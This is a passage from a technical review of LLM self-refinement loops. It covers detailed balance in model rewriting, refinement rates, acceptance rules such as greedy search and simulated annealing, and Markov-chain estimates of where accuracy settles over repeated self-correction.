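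The size of the effect is also uncertain. A separate model had reworded the comments, and even rewording them close to the original lowered scores by 1.87 points. When the evaluators wrote short or long comments directly, on a different mix of models and languages, the gap was 1.15 points instead of 2.63. All these scores come from automatic measures, with no human ratings.

The model also has to be able to use the feedback. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, every model did worse after refining an answer with its own feedback. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter one, but a 1-billion-parameter model did not. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models struggled to make full use of feedback even when its writer could see the correct answer, though the writer was not allowed to reveal it.

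These results suggest that the first priority is a check that identifies which drafts need work. If the check can also locate the fault, the prompt should include the faulty passage and a brief description of what is wrong with it. Without a trustworthy check, a long critique may do more harm than good.

### The model's preferred direction

Feedback and the model's own tendencies both influence its rewrites. If a model tends to turn one kind of text into another, repeated rewriting will drift that way whatever the scorer measures. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025, later revised) asked in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* whether this drift follows a hidden ranking of texts.

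They tested for a property from physics called *detailed balance*. Imagine a model rewriting its own output for a very long time. Detailed balance holds if, for any two texts *a* and *b*, the model goes from *a* to *b* as often as it goes from *b* to *a*:

π(*a*) *P*(*b* | *a*) = π(*b*) *P*(*a* | *b*).

Here *P*(*b* | *a*) is the probability that the model turns *a* into *b*, and π(*a*) is the share of time it spends at *a*. If this holds, one can give each text a height *V*(*a*) = −ln π(*a*), and

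ln [*P*(*b* | *a*) / *P*(*a* | *b*)] = *V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*).

The model moves downhill more readily than uphill, and the difference in height determines by how much. The condition therefore rules out one-way circuits, in which the model often goes from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c* and from *c* back to *a*, but rarely in the reverse direction. A path that returns to its starting point can't go downhill at every step.

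In the first experiment, models received a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and had to produce another such word. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 and GPT-5 Nano 645. Claude gave ATTITUDE most often. It went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 recorded attempts, but from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in only 31 of 3,542, which puts PERSONAL higher by ln(3,542/31), or about 4.7. From ATTITUDE, 98% of Claude's attempts failed because it gave an invalid word or repeated ATTITUDE. This makes ATTITUDE close to a fixed point, a text that the model returns unchanged. When each model started from 100 different words and strings, including nonsense such as ZZXX, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps.

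Claude produced too few words to form any closed loops, so Song and colleagues could not test it for detailed balance. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words, which included 140 groups of three with moves in both directions between each pair. For each group, they compared the probability of going round the loop one way with the probability of going round the other way. The two were about equal, within measurement error.

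In the second experiment, several models with various prompts proposed formulas to fit a dataset, producing 50,228 moves among 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues chose the heights that best matched the moves, then checked how well differences in height predicted the ratio of forward to backward moves. The correlation was 0.92. Randomly redirecting the moves reduced it to about 0, and simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly gave 0.97.

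The correlation was lower for other tasks, at 0.77 for GPT-5 Nano's words and 0.58 for a task in which another model named five-letter words starting with S. In a control task with no meaningful order, where the model's output served only as the seed for a random string of digits, the correlation was 0.37 and 0.43 for two sets of models. Detailed balance therefore seems to be a fair approximation for some tasks and a rough one for others. It can be tested only on pairs of texts between which the model moves in both directions, which leaves out most of the recorded moves.

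Song and colleagues found that the texts at the bottom of a model's hidden ranking need not be the best. They built a formula for height in the ranking using features such as an expression's complexity and whether its syntax was valid, but not how well the expression fitted the data. The formula still predicted the direction of 70% of the common moves. Models often moved to expressions that were lower in height but fitted the data no better. A loop that keeps every rewrite can therefore move steadily towards the kind of text the model tends to write without getting closer to what the user wants.

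Song and colleagues suggest using the drift while the drafts are poor, then weakening it once they are good so that the model explores more widely. *CUCo* (2026), a system for designing code that combines computation with communication, does roughly the opposite. It starts with a high sampling temperature and mostly full rewrites, then switches to a low temperature and mostly small edits. The first approach makes sense if the model's habits keep a good draft from improving, and the second if a good draft mainly needs small repairs.

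### Small improvements or new ideas

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, provide some evidence for small repairs. They ran the same search with 15 models, most of them older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on eight tasks, two each in planning round trips, writing prompts, finding equations and packing items into bins. The search kept a pool of candidates instead of a single draft. In each of 30 rounds, they showed the model a few of the best candidates with their scores and asked for better ones. Every model started from the same pool, and the experiment produced about 72,000 candidates.

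How well a model did without the search only partly predicted how well it did with it. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8 without the search, well below GPT-4o's 53.3, but with the search it had the highest average of all the models, 81.6 to GPT-4o's 77.4.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for features of a search that predicted its final score. *Novelty* was the distance between a new candidate and the most similar earlier one. The *breakthrough rate* was the share of rounds that produced a new best score.

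| Predictor | Standardised effect | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.1% |
| Score without the search | 0.32 | 10.3% |
| Breakthrough rate | 0.45 | 19.8% |
| Breakthrough rate and score without the search | 0.39 and 0.23 | 24.6% |

Novelty explained almost nothing, and it was associated with breakthroughs only when the candidates in a round were similar to one another. This suggests that new ideas helped mainly when they varied something that already worked.

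A search with more breakthroughs will tend to finish higher almost by definition. Each search started from the same pool as the searches it was compared with, so its final score was the starting score plus the gains from its breakthroughs. The more informative result is that many small gains generally beat a few large ones.

A second measure, the *local refinement rate*, comes closer to the improvement probability. It is the share of valid new candidates that score higher than the ones the language model was shown. It was the strongest predictor in a statistical model that also included the score without the search and the size of the changes. Larger changes went with worse final scores, but this link disappeared after accounting for the refinement rate. Larger changes seem to do badly only because fewer of them are improvements.

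To test whether refinement causes success, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a strong refiner's proposals with those of a weaker one. They paired models that scored similarly without the search. On 60-city trips, they mixed proposals from Mistral's 24-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. Results got worse as more proposals came from the weaker refiner, and the same happened with bin packing. The effect was smaller and less consistent for writing prompts, the only one of the three tasks where the candidates were ordinary text.

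This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the mix. But swapping models changes the reasoning and variety of the proposals as well as how often they are improvements, so the experiment can't show that raising one model's refinement rate, say with a better prompt, would raise its final score. A test at eight sampling temperatures gives more direct evidence, because it varies the proposals of a single model. For round trips, temperatures with a higher refinement rate also gave better final results, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92 for the two Mistral models. For equations, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.32, which could easily be chance with only eight temperatures.

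Anyone building a loop can measure a prompt's refinement rate before relying on it. One way is to have the model write 20 rewrites of each of five typical drafts and count how many score higher than the draft they started from. If 10 of the 100 do, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to tell a promising prompt from a hopeless one. The sample should include drafts that have already been through a few rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' searches, breakthroughs came mostly in the early rounds, so testing only first drafts would make the prompt look better than it is.

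## Deciding whether to keep a rewrite

Most rewrites of a decent draft fail to improve it, so a loop needs a rule for what to do with each one. Always accept, greedy acceptance and simulated annealing differ mainly in the third step of this procedure:

1. The scorer rates the current draft, *y*, and the model receives feedback on it. If the feedback lists no faults, or the loop has used up its steps, the loop stops.
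2. The model samples a rewrite, *c*, and the scorer rates it.
3. The rule decides whether *c* replaces *y*.
   - Always accept: *c* replaces *y*, whatever the scores.
   - Greedy acceptance: *c* replaces *y* only if it scores higher.
   - Simulated annealing: *c* replaces *y* if it scores at least as high. If it scores lower, the program calculates a probability from the size of the fall and the current temperature, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps *c* if the number is below the probability.
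4. Annealing lowers its temperature. The loop goes back to the first step with whichever draft it now holds.

At a very high temperature, annealing keeps nearly every rewrite, much like the always-accept rule. As the temperature approaches zero, it keeps only rewrites that score at least as high as the current draft, so it differs from greedy acceptance only in keeping ties.

Under greedy acceptance, the current draft always has the highest score so far. Under the other two rules it may not, so the program has to store the best draft separately in order to return it.

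### The annealing formula

In LLMRefine, Xu and colleagues keep a lower-scoring rewrite with probability

*p* = exp[(*s*(*c*) − *s*(*y*)) / (*nT*)],

where *T* is the temperature and *n* is a constant. The temperature starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% after each step. They tried constants from 1 to 10 on an earlier year's translations and chose 4.

If the current translation has one minor error and the rewrite has one major error, the score falls from −1 to −5. At the first step, *nT* is 3.2, so the probability of keeping the rewrite is exp(−4/3.2), or 0.29. The table gives the probabilities for this and other changes.

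| Change in score | Example | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | One more minor error | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| −4 | A major error in place of a minor one | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| −5 | One more major error | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With 10% cooling per step, the rule rarely accepts a large fall in score by the tenth step. It still keeps almost half of the rewrites that add a minor error, so it isn't close to greedy acceptance.

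The paper defines the constant *n* inconsistently, also giving it as the maximum number of iterations, which was 10. With that value, the rule would keep a rewrite that lowered the score from −1 to −5 with probability 0.61 at the first step and 0.28 at the tenth. The results probably come from the tuned value of 4, but someone copying the formula as printed would get a rule that accepts worse rewrites much more often.

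The right temperature also depends on the units of the score. LLMRefine's summaries have scores from 1 to 5, and replacing a minor error with a major one lowers the score by 2 points instead of 4. With the same constant, the rule would keep that rewrite with probability 0.54 at the first step.

Textbook annealing is guaranteed to reach the best state eventually if the moves and the cooling schedule are suitable, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a run of limited length (*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026). The simple formula also assumes symmetric moves, meaning that the program is as likely to propose *c* from *y* as *y* from *c*. A language model's proposals can be far from symmetric. In the word experiment by Song and colleagues, Claude changed PERSONAL to ATTITUDE every time, but changed ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in fewer than 1% of attempts. The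 exact formula would multiply exp[(*s*(*c*) − *s*(*y*))/(*nT*)] by the ratio of the reverse and forward proposal probabilities, *q*(*y* | *c*)/*q*(*c* | *y*). That ratio is about 0.009 for the move from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE, so the program would nearly always reject ATTITUDE even if the two words had the same score.

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* asks its model for reversible changes, but notes that this doesn't make a change and its reverse equally likely, and treats its acceptance rule as approximate. Neither it nor LLMRefine corrects for the difference. The omission has little practical effect, because ten steps are far too few for annealing's convergence guarantee to matter, but it means that the case for annealing text has to rest on experiments.

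### When a worse draft is worth keeping

Keeping a worse draft helps only if it is a better starting point than the one it replaces. An invented example shows roughly how much better it must be. Suppose one in 50 rewrites of the current draft is free of errors, half score 4 points lower, and the rest change nothing. Of the rewrites of the lower-scoring draft, one in ten is free of errors, half restore the earlier draft, and the rest change nothing. The loop runs for up to ten steps and stops early if it reaches the error-free text. The results below use LLMRefine's temperatures.

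| Rule | Reaches the error-free text | Ends on the worse draft |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 18% | 0% |
| Simulated annealing | 25% | 3% |
| Always accept | 43% | 27% |

In this example, a rewrite of the worse draft is five times as likely to be free of errors as a rewrite of the better one, and annealing's success rate is 7 percentage points higher than greedy acceptance's. If one rewrite in 50 were free of errors whichever draft it started from, all three rules would succeed 18% of the time, and always accepting the rewrite would end on the worse draft 41% of the time.

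Always accept does best at finding the error-free text in the first case because it spends the most time on the worse draft. When it fails, though, it can return a draft worse than one it found earlier. Storing the best draft fixes this with almost no overhead and makes always accept a reasonable search method. The hill-climbing version of ReLoc, a code search method by Lyu and colleagues, works much like this.

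### Annealing in LLMRefine

Xu and colleagues ran all three rules for up to ten steps on translations, long answers and summaries. Scores under the always-accept rule usually peaked after one or two steps and then fluctuated, while scores under the other two rose for longer. Annealing was sometimes behind greedy acceptance after the first step, but overtook it between the second and fourth. The table gives the average gain over the first draft after one and five steps, for drafts that the error finder had flagged. The measures are the same as in the earlier one-step test, but the first drafts' scores differ, so the gains can be compared only within this table.

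| Rule and number of steps | Chinese–English 2022 | Chinese–English 2023 | English–German 2022 | English–German 2023 | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept, 1 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +7.9 | +0.9 |
| Greedy, 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +7.2 | +1.4 |
| Annealing, 1 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +7.1 | +1.4 |
| Always accept, 5 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +7.1 | +1.3 |
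| Greedy, 5 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +7.4 | +1.3 |
| Annealing, 5 | +2.5 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +8.1 | +2.2 |

After five steps, annealing had the largest gain in every column, beating the next best rule by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Over the whole experiment, Xu and colleagues report that it beat greedy acceptance by an average of 0.5 points for Chinese to English, 0.9 for English to German, 0.7 for long answers and 0.9 for summaries. Always accepting the rewrite did better than greedy acceptance on some tests and worse on others.

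These differences are small. The rules already differed by up to 0.8 points after one step, before the temperature had fallen. On the long-answer task, the first rewrite added 7 or 8 points under every rule, so the choice of rule mattered much less there than rewriting once.

The human comparison is better evidence. Professional translators compared the English-to-German translations after five steps. They preferred annealing to always accepting in 38% of cases and preferred always accepting in 24%, or 1.56 wins per loss before rounding. Against greedy acceptance, annealing won 31% and lost 22%, or 1.38 wins per loss. If the translators judged all 465 flagged drafts, annealing had about 143 wins and 103 losses against greedy acceptance, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Each pair had only one rater, but annealing's output seems to have been better.

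The harder question is whether accepting worse drafts made it better, because the annealing runs differed from the greedy ones in two other ways.

The first is ties. Greedy acceptance got stuck on the translation about the meal that "had been waiting", while annealing escaped by accepting candidates with the same score of −5. A greedy rule that accepted ties would have allowed all of those moves, so the escape did not depend on annealing's ability to accept worse candidates. Ties should be common when the score is a sum of ones and fives, so they may also explain much of the overall gain.

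The second difference is in how the model sampled its rewrites. In the annealing runs, the sampling temperature fell along with the acceptance temperature and reached 0.52 by the fifth step, while it stayed at 0.8 in runs with the other two rules. The later rewrites under annealing were therefore less random, which could have improved them whatever the acceptance rule.

A cleaner test would compare annealing with a greedy loop that accepts rewrites that tie the current score and lowers its sampling temperature on the same schedule. Each loop would also return the best draft it found. LLMRefine returns the last draft, so annealing and always accept can replace a translation that has one minor error with one that has a major error near the end, when the loop may have no steps left to repair it. Greedy acceptance avoids this problem because it never accepts a lower-scoring draft, so the published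 comparison may understate how well the other two rules can perform.

### Whether to keep ties

Recent systems differ on whether to keep ties, which is a small change to greedy acceptance. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps them to add variety when improving programs for mathematical problems. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the highest-scoring edit replaces that program if its score is equal or higher. A tied edit therefore replaces the current program only when no edit scores higher.

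*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), a general analysis of acceptance rules, rejects ties because two states with equal scores could replace each other forever. This cycling is a serious problem for a system that runs indefinitely and puts every accepted version into use. In a ten-step loop, it can waste steps but can't lower the score. The twelve-word notice escaped its local optimum through a tie, and coarse scores such as error counts produce many more ties. For a short loop, accepting ties seems better, with a cap on how many it may accept in a row.

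### The case for greedy acceptance

Yitao Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, argues that annealing has little to offer when a language model proposes the changes. Textbook annealing was designed for random changes, most of which are bad, and it accepts some bad ones in order to cross from one good region to another. A language model makes informed proposals. Li's argument has three steps:

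1. The model's proposals fall within a narrow region of the possible candidates, because its training has given it firm ideas about what usually works.
2. If the score has only one peak within that region, greedy acceptance will climb to it. There is no valley to cross, so annealing can only step down from the slope or the summit.
3. Even if the region has some minor peaks, the falls between them are small. When the falls are small compared with the temperature, annealing accepts almost all of them and turns into an undirected random walk.

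Li compared greedy acceptance with annealing on two tasks, with three runs of each and Claude Opus 4.6 as the proposer. In the first task, the model wrote rules to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from measurements of cell samples. The starting rules classified 86.0% of the test cases correctly. On average, greedy acceptance raised this to 95.9% in 3.3 rounds, and annealing raised it to 94.1% in 6.7 rounds. In the second task, the model adjusted 12 settings of XGBoost, a standard prediction program, on census data. The score was the probability that the program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Greedy acceptance reached 0.9314 with about 13 evaluations, and annealing reached 0.9313 with about 28.

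These results give no sign that annealing helps, and they are only weak evidence that it hurts. The tumour test had 114 cases, so the gap of 1.8 points amounts to two patients. The annealing runs also varied a lot, and with three runs per rule a gap of this size could easily be chance. On the census data, the whole gain from tuning was about 0.002, and Li says that differences below about 0.005 are too small to detect with three runs. Greedy search used fewer evaluations at least partly because its stopping rule ended a run after two failed rounds in a row, while the annealing runs on the census data lasted ten rounds.

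The first step of the argument has good support. On the census data, every run ended with similar settings, such as decision trees 5 to 7 levels deep, and having a second language model suggest changes didn't improve the results. CMA-ES, a conventional optimizer, found an unusual combination with trees 8 levels deep that scored slightly higher. None of the language model's runs proposed that combination, so no acceptance rule could have kept it.

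The evidence for a single peak is weaker, because runs that start from the same settings and use the same model could all stop at the same local optimum. In a third task, tuning 16 settings for an image classifier, two greedy runs ended with identical settings and 85.8% accuracy. The third run kept a different training method and ended at 84.1% on the test images, below the 84.5% it started with. That run may have reached a second peak or stopped too soon.

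Small falls in score don't turn annealing into a random walk if the temperature is low enough. If almost every fall is smaller than some amount ε, setting *T* to ε/2.3 means that annealing accepts a fall of size ε only 10% of the time. Small falls are therefore no reason to expect annealing to fail. Li scaled the temperature to the score, but chose it so that the rule would accept a typical fall 85% of the time in the first round. On the tumour task, a typical fall meant one more misclassified patient, and the rule would have accepted two more with probability 0.72. Li found that the falls it accepted there were mostly harmful, which may show only that the temperature was too high.

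On the census data, the opposite happened. Li lowers the temperature by 30% each round, so the chance of accepting a typical fall would drop from 85% in the first round to 51% in the fifth and 2% in the tenth. If every round proposed such a fall, the rule would accept about four in ten. Li reports that it rarely accepted any, perhaps because the model had up to three attempts per round to find an improvement. A search that rarely accepts a fall is not on a random walk, so a random walk can't explain the result.

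Li's argument is also in tension with its own first step, which assumes that the model's proposals are well informed. Annealing at a high temperature accepts every rewrite, but this makes the search undirected only if the proposals are undirected. If they are well informed, a loop that accepts them all should tend toward better outputs, at least for a few rounds. Basic Self-Refine keeps every rewrite and still improved most of its outputs.

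### From settings and programs to prose

Rule files and program settings are easier to search than prose. A language model has been trained on many examples of good settings for common programs. It can change one of 12 values without touching the others, and a test on thousands of cases gives a fairly precise score. A better opening paragraph might repeat the second paragraph or clash with the ending, in which case the score will improve only after further changes. Two articles with quite different structures can both be good while every version between them is muddled. Prose is therefore less likely to have a single peak in quality, although a model that strongly favors certain ways of writing may explore only a small part of the possibilities.

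Some of Li's reasoning still applies, because a language model can make several coordinated changes in one step, which reduces the need to pass through bad drafts. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a system for building personal assistants, one proposal can change a tool's description, the prompt, the software that runs the model and the settings for generating text together. A greedy search with these compound changes did better than an evolutionary search over the same options, and restricting what the model could change lowered accuracy. Greedy acceptance can still get stuck, but only if the model fails to suggest a useful combination.

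Older text-editing programs also show a link between the types of edits available and the rule for accepting them. Mou reports using annealing for most tasks, but hill climbing for summarization, where the search space was simpler, and for simplification, where the team had designed the edits with particular care.

*GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy acceptance with annealing for editing written instructions for a language model. The program deleted, swapped, paraphrased or restored phrases at random and tested each version on 100 examples. On eight classification tasks, the original instructions gave an average accuracy of 55.37%. Greedy acceptance raised this to 57.79% and annealing to 57.46%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, and the better method varied by task.

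Annealing didn't help in this test, although by Li's account it should have, because the edits were random. But the test gave annealing little chance to help. The search lasted at most ten rounds, ended after three failures in a row, and returned the current instruction even if an earlier one had scored higher.

Work on numerical problems also suggests that the temperature is hard to set. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) searched for tight arrangements of shapes such as hexagons. High temperatures kept the search from fully refining an arrangement, and low ones barely improved its chance of escaping a local optimum. Accepting worse arrangements could also make the search abandon one that was leading to the best.

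Greedy acceptance has a mixed record outside prose. Beck and colleagues used their version to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius, and it set a record among published methods after 14 rounds of 512 edits. On another problem, they tried adding a pool of good programs, deliberately diverse examples, separate subpopulations and several other features, but none gave a significant advantage. However, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) found that hill climbing on the same circle problem started strongly and soon levelled off, while a search that also returned to earlier programs kept improving. The number of edits may explain the difference. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use few samples, whereas Beck and colleagues made about 7,000 edits, enough to find very rare improvements. A loop limited to ten rewrites of an essay is closer to ShinkaEvolve's situation.

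### Rules stricter than greedy

Greedy acceptance keeps any rewrite that raises the score, however slightly, so with a noisy scorer it keeps some that are no better. *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (2023) reports that, in one experiment, greedy search got trapped easily and that it also accepted harmful edits because it tested each one on too few examples. One possible way to avoid accepting such edits is to require a minimum gain, called a *margin*, before a rewrite replaces the current draft.

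Hamm and Zhang tested margins on a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem. They started with a good prompt, so real improvements were scarce, and used fresh problems for each of 100 decisions. In ten runs without a margin, they accepted 120 edits, 54 of which brought no gain on a separate test. The average score fell by more than 2 percentage points at some point in seven of those runs. With a margin of one standard error (the typical size of the random error in the measured gain), they accepted 39 edits over ten runs, and no run had such a fall. The final improvement was almost the same, at 3.4 points compared with 3.7 without a margin. With a margin of two standard errors, it was 1.3 points.

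Stricter rules didn't help in Hu and Tang's experiments, where models rewrote their own instructions. One rule picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, this rule ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, and a rule based on a pilot study ended 2.1 points below. Neither difference was clearly more than chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on one task, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected real improvements along with false ones.

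How the two studies reused questions may explain the difference between them. Hu and Tang's loops scored every version on the same questions, so a version that scored well by luck kept its score, which already worked somewhat like a margin. Hamm and Zhang's loops drew new questions for each decision, which removed the lucky score and made an explicit margin more useful.

A total score can also rise while one part of the work gets worse. In one of Hamm and Zhang's runs, an accepted edit raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% while accuracy on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Checking each category against the previous version limits the loss at each step, but small losses can add up. Checking against the starting version limits the total loss. In the experiment, this prevented every loss of more than 20 points in a category, but the average gain was about 6 points lower than the 44 points from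 greedy acceptance. For an article, the equivalent would be to check each rewrite against the first draft for lost facts, even when its overall rating has gone up.

### Matching the rule to the loop

Always accepting the rewrite suits a loop of one or two rewrites with specific feedback, especially if no scorer is reliable enough to compare the drafts. This rule also needs the least computation, since the program can leave all the scoring to the end and then choose among the saved drafts. The main risk is that the model's rewrites tend to make good drafts worse, as PaLM 2's did when it was simply asked to improve correct German translations.

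Greedy acceptance is the best starting point when the score is reasonably accurate and the model can make large, informed changes. It protects a good draft from the many rewrites that would harm it, and it has no temperature to set. If the score is coarse, it should also accept rewrites that tie with the current draft. A noisy score calls for either repeated ratings or a small minimum improvement before a rewrite is accepted.

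Annealing has produced the best results on prose, in LLMRefine, but nobody has separated the effect of accepting worse drafts from the effects of accepting ties and lowering the sampling temperature. It suits long searches with small edits best, where a good text is hard to reach without passing through a worse one. To set the annealing temperature, a builder can measure the typical fall in score, *d*, from a few dozen rewrites and choose the probability *p* of accepting it. In the usual formula without the extra constant, the temperature is then *d*/ln(1/*p*). For a typical fall of 4 points, accepting one in five at the start requires a temperature of about 2.5, and accepting one in a hundred at the end requires about 0.9.

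## Where a loop settles when every rewrite is kept

A loop that keeps every rewrite may improve the text at first, because language models often improve a rough draft. But it also keeps rewrites that make the text worse, so it may not stay at the best version it reaches. Where it settles depends on which rewrites the model tends to produce from each text.

A random process is a *Markov chain* if the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state. A refinement loop qualifies if each round gives the model only the current draft and the same instructions. Basic Self-Refine doesn't quite qualify, because its prompt also includes the earlier drafts.

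If it runs for long enough, a Markov chain with a finite number of states enters a set of states that it never leaves. The set might be a single text, which is then a fixed point. It might be two texts that the model turns into each other, or millions of texts. Within the set, each text gets a certain share of the chain's time in the long run, wherever in the set the chain started. (The hidden ranking that Song and colleagues looked for orders texts by these shares.)

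Nobody can measure the share of drafts that each possible text accounts for. But if a task has right answers, one can label each draft right or wrong and track the share that are right from round to round.

### Right answers lost, wrong answers fixed

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the split with two rates. The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a right answer stays right after a rewrite. The critique score (CS) is the chance that a rewrite turns a wrong answer into a right one.

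Let *A*ₜ be the accuracy after *t* rewrites, meaning the share of questions with a right answer. After the next rewrite, the right answers consist of those that survived and those that the model has just fixed:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = CL × *A*ₜ + CS × (1 − *A*ₜ).

The accuracy stays the same from one round to the next only if *A*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ. Solving for that value gives the limit:

*L* = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the loop gets there:

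*A*ₜ₊₁ − *L* = (CL − CS) × (*A*ₜ − *L*).

Each rewrite therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by CL − CS.

Suppose the model keeps 90% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones at each rewrite. Accuracy then approaches 0.2/0.3, or 0.667, and each rewrite closes 30% of the remaining gap. The table shows one loop that starts below this limit and one that starts above it. The last column adds a perfect test, which recognises every right answer and stops the loop from discarding any.

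| Rewrites | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.8 | Start at 0.5, perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The same model with the same prompt improves one set of answers and worsens the other. At the limit, accuracy stays at two-thirds, though individual answers still change. Each round, the model gets a tenth of the correct answers wrong and fixes a fifth of the wrong ones, and both changes amount to 6.7% of the questions.

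The limit depends only on the ratio between the rate at which the model loses right answers and the rate at which it fixes wrong ones. A model that loses 1% of its right answers and fixes 2% of its wrong ones has the same limit of 0.667, but takes far longer to approach it.

With the perfect test, CL is 1, so the limit is also 1 as long as the model fixes some errors. This is greedy acceptance with a perfect scorer. Five rewrites raise accuracy from 0.5 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the loop that keeps everything, even though the rewrites themselves are no better.

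### Rates measured in real models

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) measured both rates for 29 open models. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer once, without outside feedback. The table gives four of the results. Its last column shows the result of applying the formula from Yang and colleagues to Zhang's rates.

| Model and task | First answers right | Right answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers fixed (CS) | Right after one rewrite | Calculated limit |
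|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17% | 81% | 35% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 80% | 96% | 48% | 86% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, yes/no reading questions | 86% | 99% | 21% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions | 89% | 95% | 35% | 88% | 87% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it started with few right answers. The larger one started above the accuracy at which its loop would settle, and it lost a point.

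Keeping every rewrite lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang could check only two of the runs against complete records, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five wordings with 11 models on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Wordings that pushed the model to change its answer made it fix more errors, but increased how often it spoiled right answers even more. A more critical prompt can therefore raise CS and still lower the limit.

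### Does the formula predict later rounds?

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on some of the 64 possible pairings of eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, with eight sets of questions. They estimated the two rates from the first rewrite and used them to predict accuracy over five rewrites. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. The last four rewrites are better evidence for the formula than the first, because the rates were estimated from the first.

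When Llama 3 8B was given a mixture of right and wrong first answers, it reached the same final accuracy wherever it started between 0% and 100%. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school mathematics started above the limit and fell towards it.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tested the formula more strictly by estimating the rates on 80% of the questions and predicting the accuracy on the other 20%. They challenged older models over ten turns with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". With "Think again", the prediction for the tenth turn on a set of mathematics questions was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models could see the whole conversation, so the process wasn't strictly a Markov chain, but the formula still worked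 fairly well.

The limits that He and colleagues calculated are less certain than the ten-turn predictions because they can lie well outside the range observed. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy began at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% during the experiment, but its calculated limit is 25.8%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% and gained about 2 points. The formula allows this gain because a low starting accuracy can be below the limit. The gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model was correcting itself. If it picked at random among five options every time, both rates would be 0.2, and its accuracy would rise from 10% and settle at 20%.

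Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also derived the limit in *MarkovScale* and found that it differed from the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by an average of 2.9 points across five mathematics benchmarks. Part of this agreement may be automatic, because they define the limit using rates observed during the run. In a long run, the number of answers that turn right nearly equals the number that turn wrong, and the formula then gives roughly the run's average accuracy. The prediction is more useful when the rates come from a few early rounds or from other questions.

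### Easy errors go first

The formula assumes that CL and CS stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this for Llama 3 8B and found that both rates stayed nearly constant. But there is good reason to doubt that this holds in general, because CS is an average over the questions that are still wrong, and every rewrite changes which questions those are. If the model fixes the easy errors first, the remaining ones are harder and CS falls.

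The loop with the perfect test starts with half its answers wrong. Suppose half of these errors are easy, with a 36% chance of being fixed in each round, and the other half are hard, with a 4% chance. The average chance is still 20% in the first round. But after five rounds, accuracy is 77% instead of the predicted 84%, and CS has dropped to 8%. After ten rounds, accuracy is 83% instead of 95%.

CL can change in the opposite direction because the model replaces its least stable correct answers with wrong ones early, leaving those it rarely changes.

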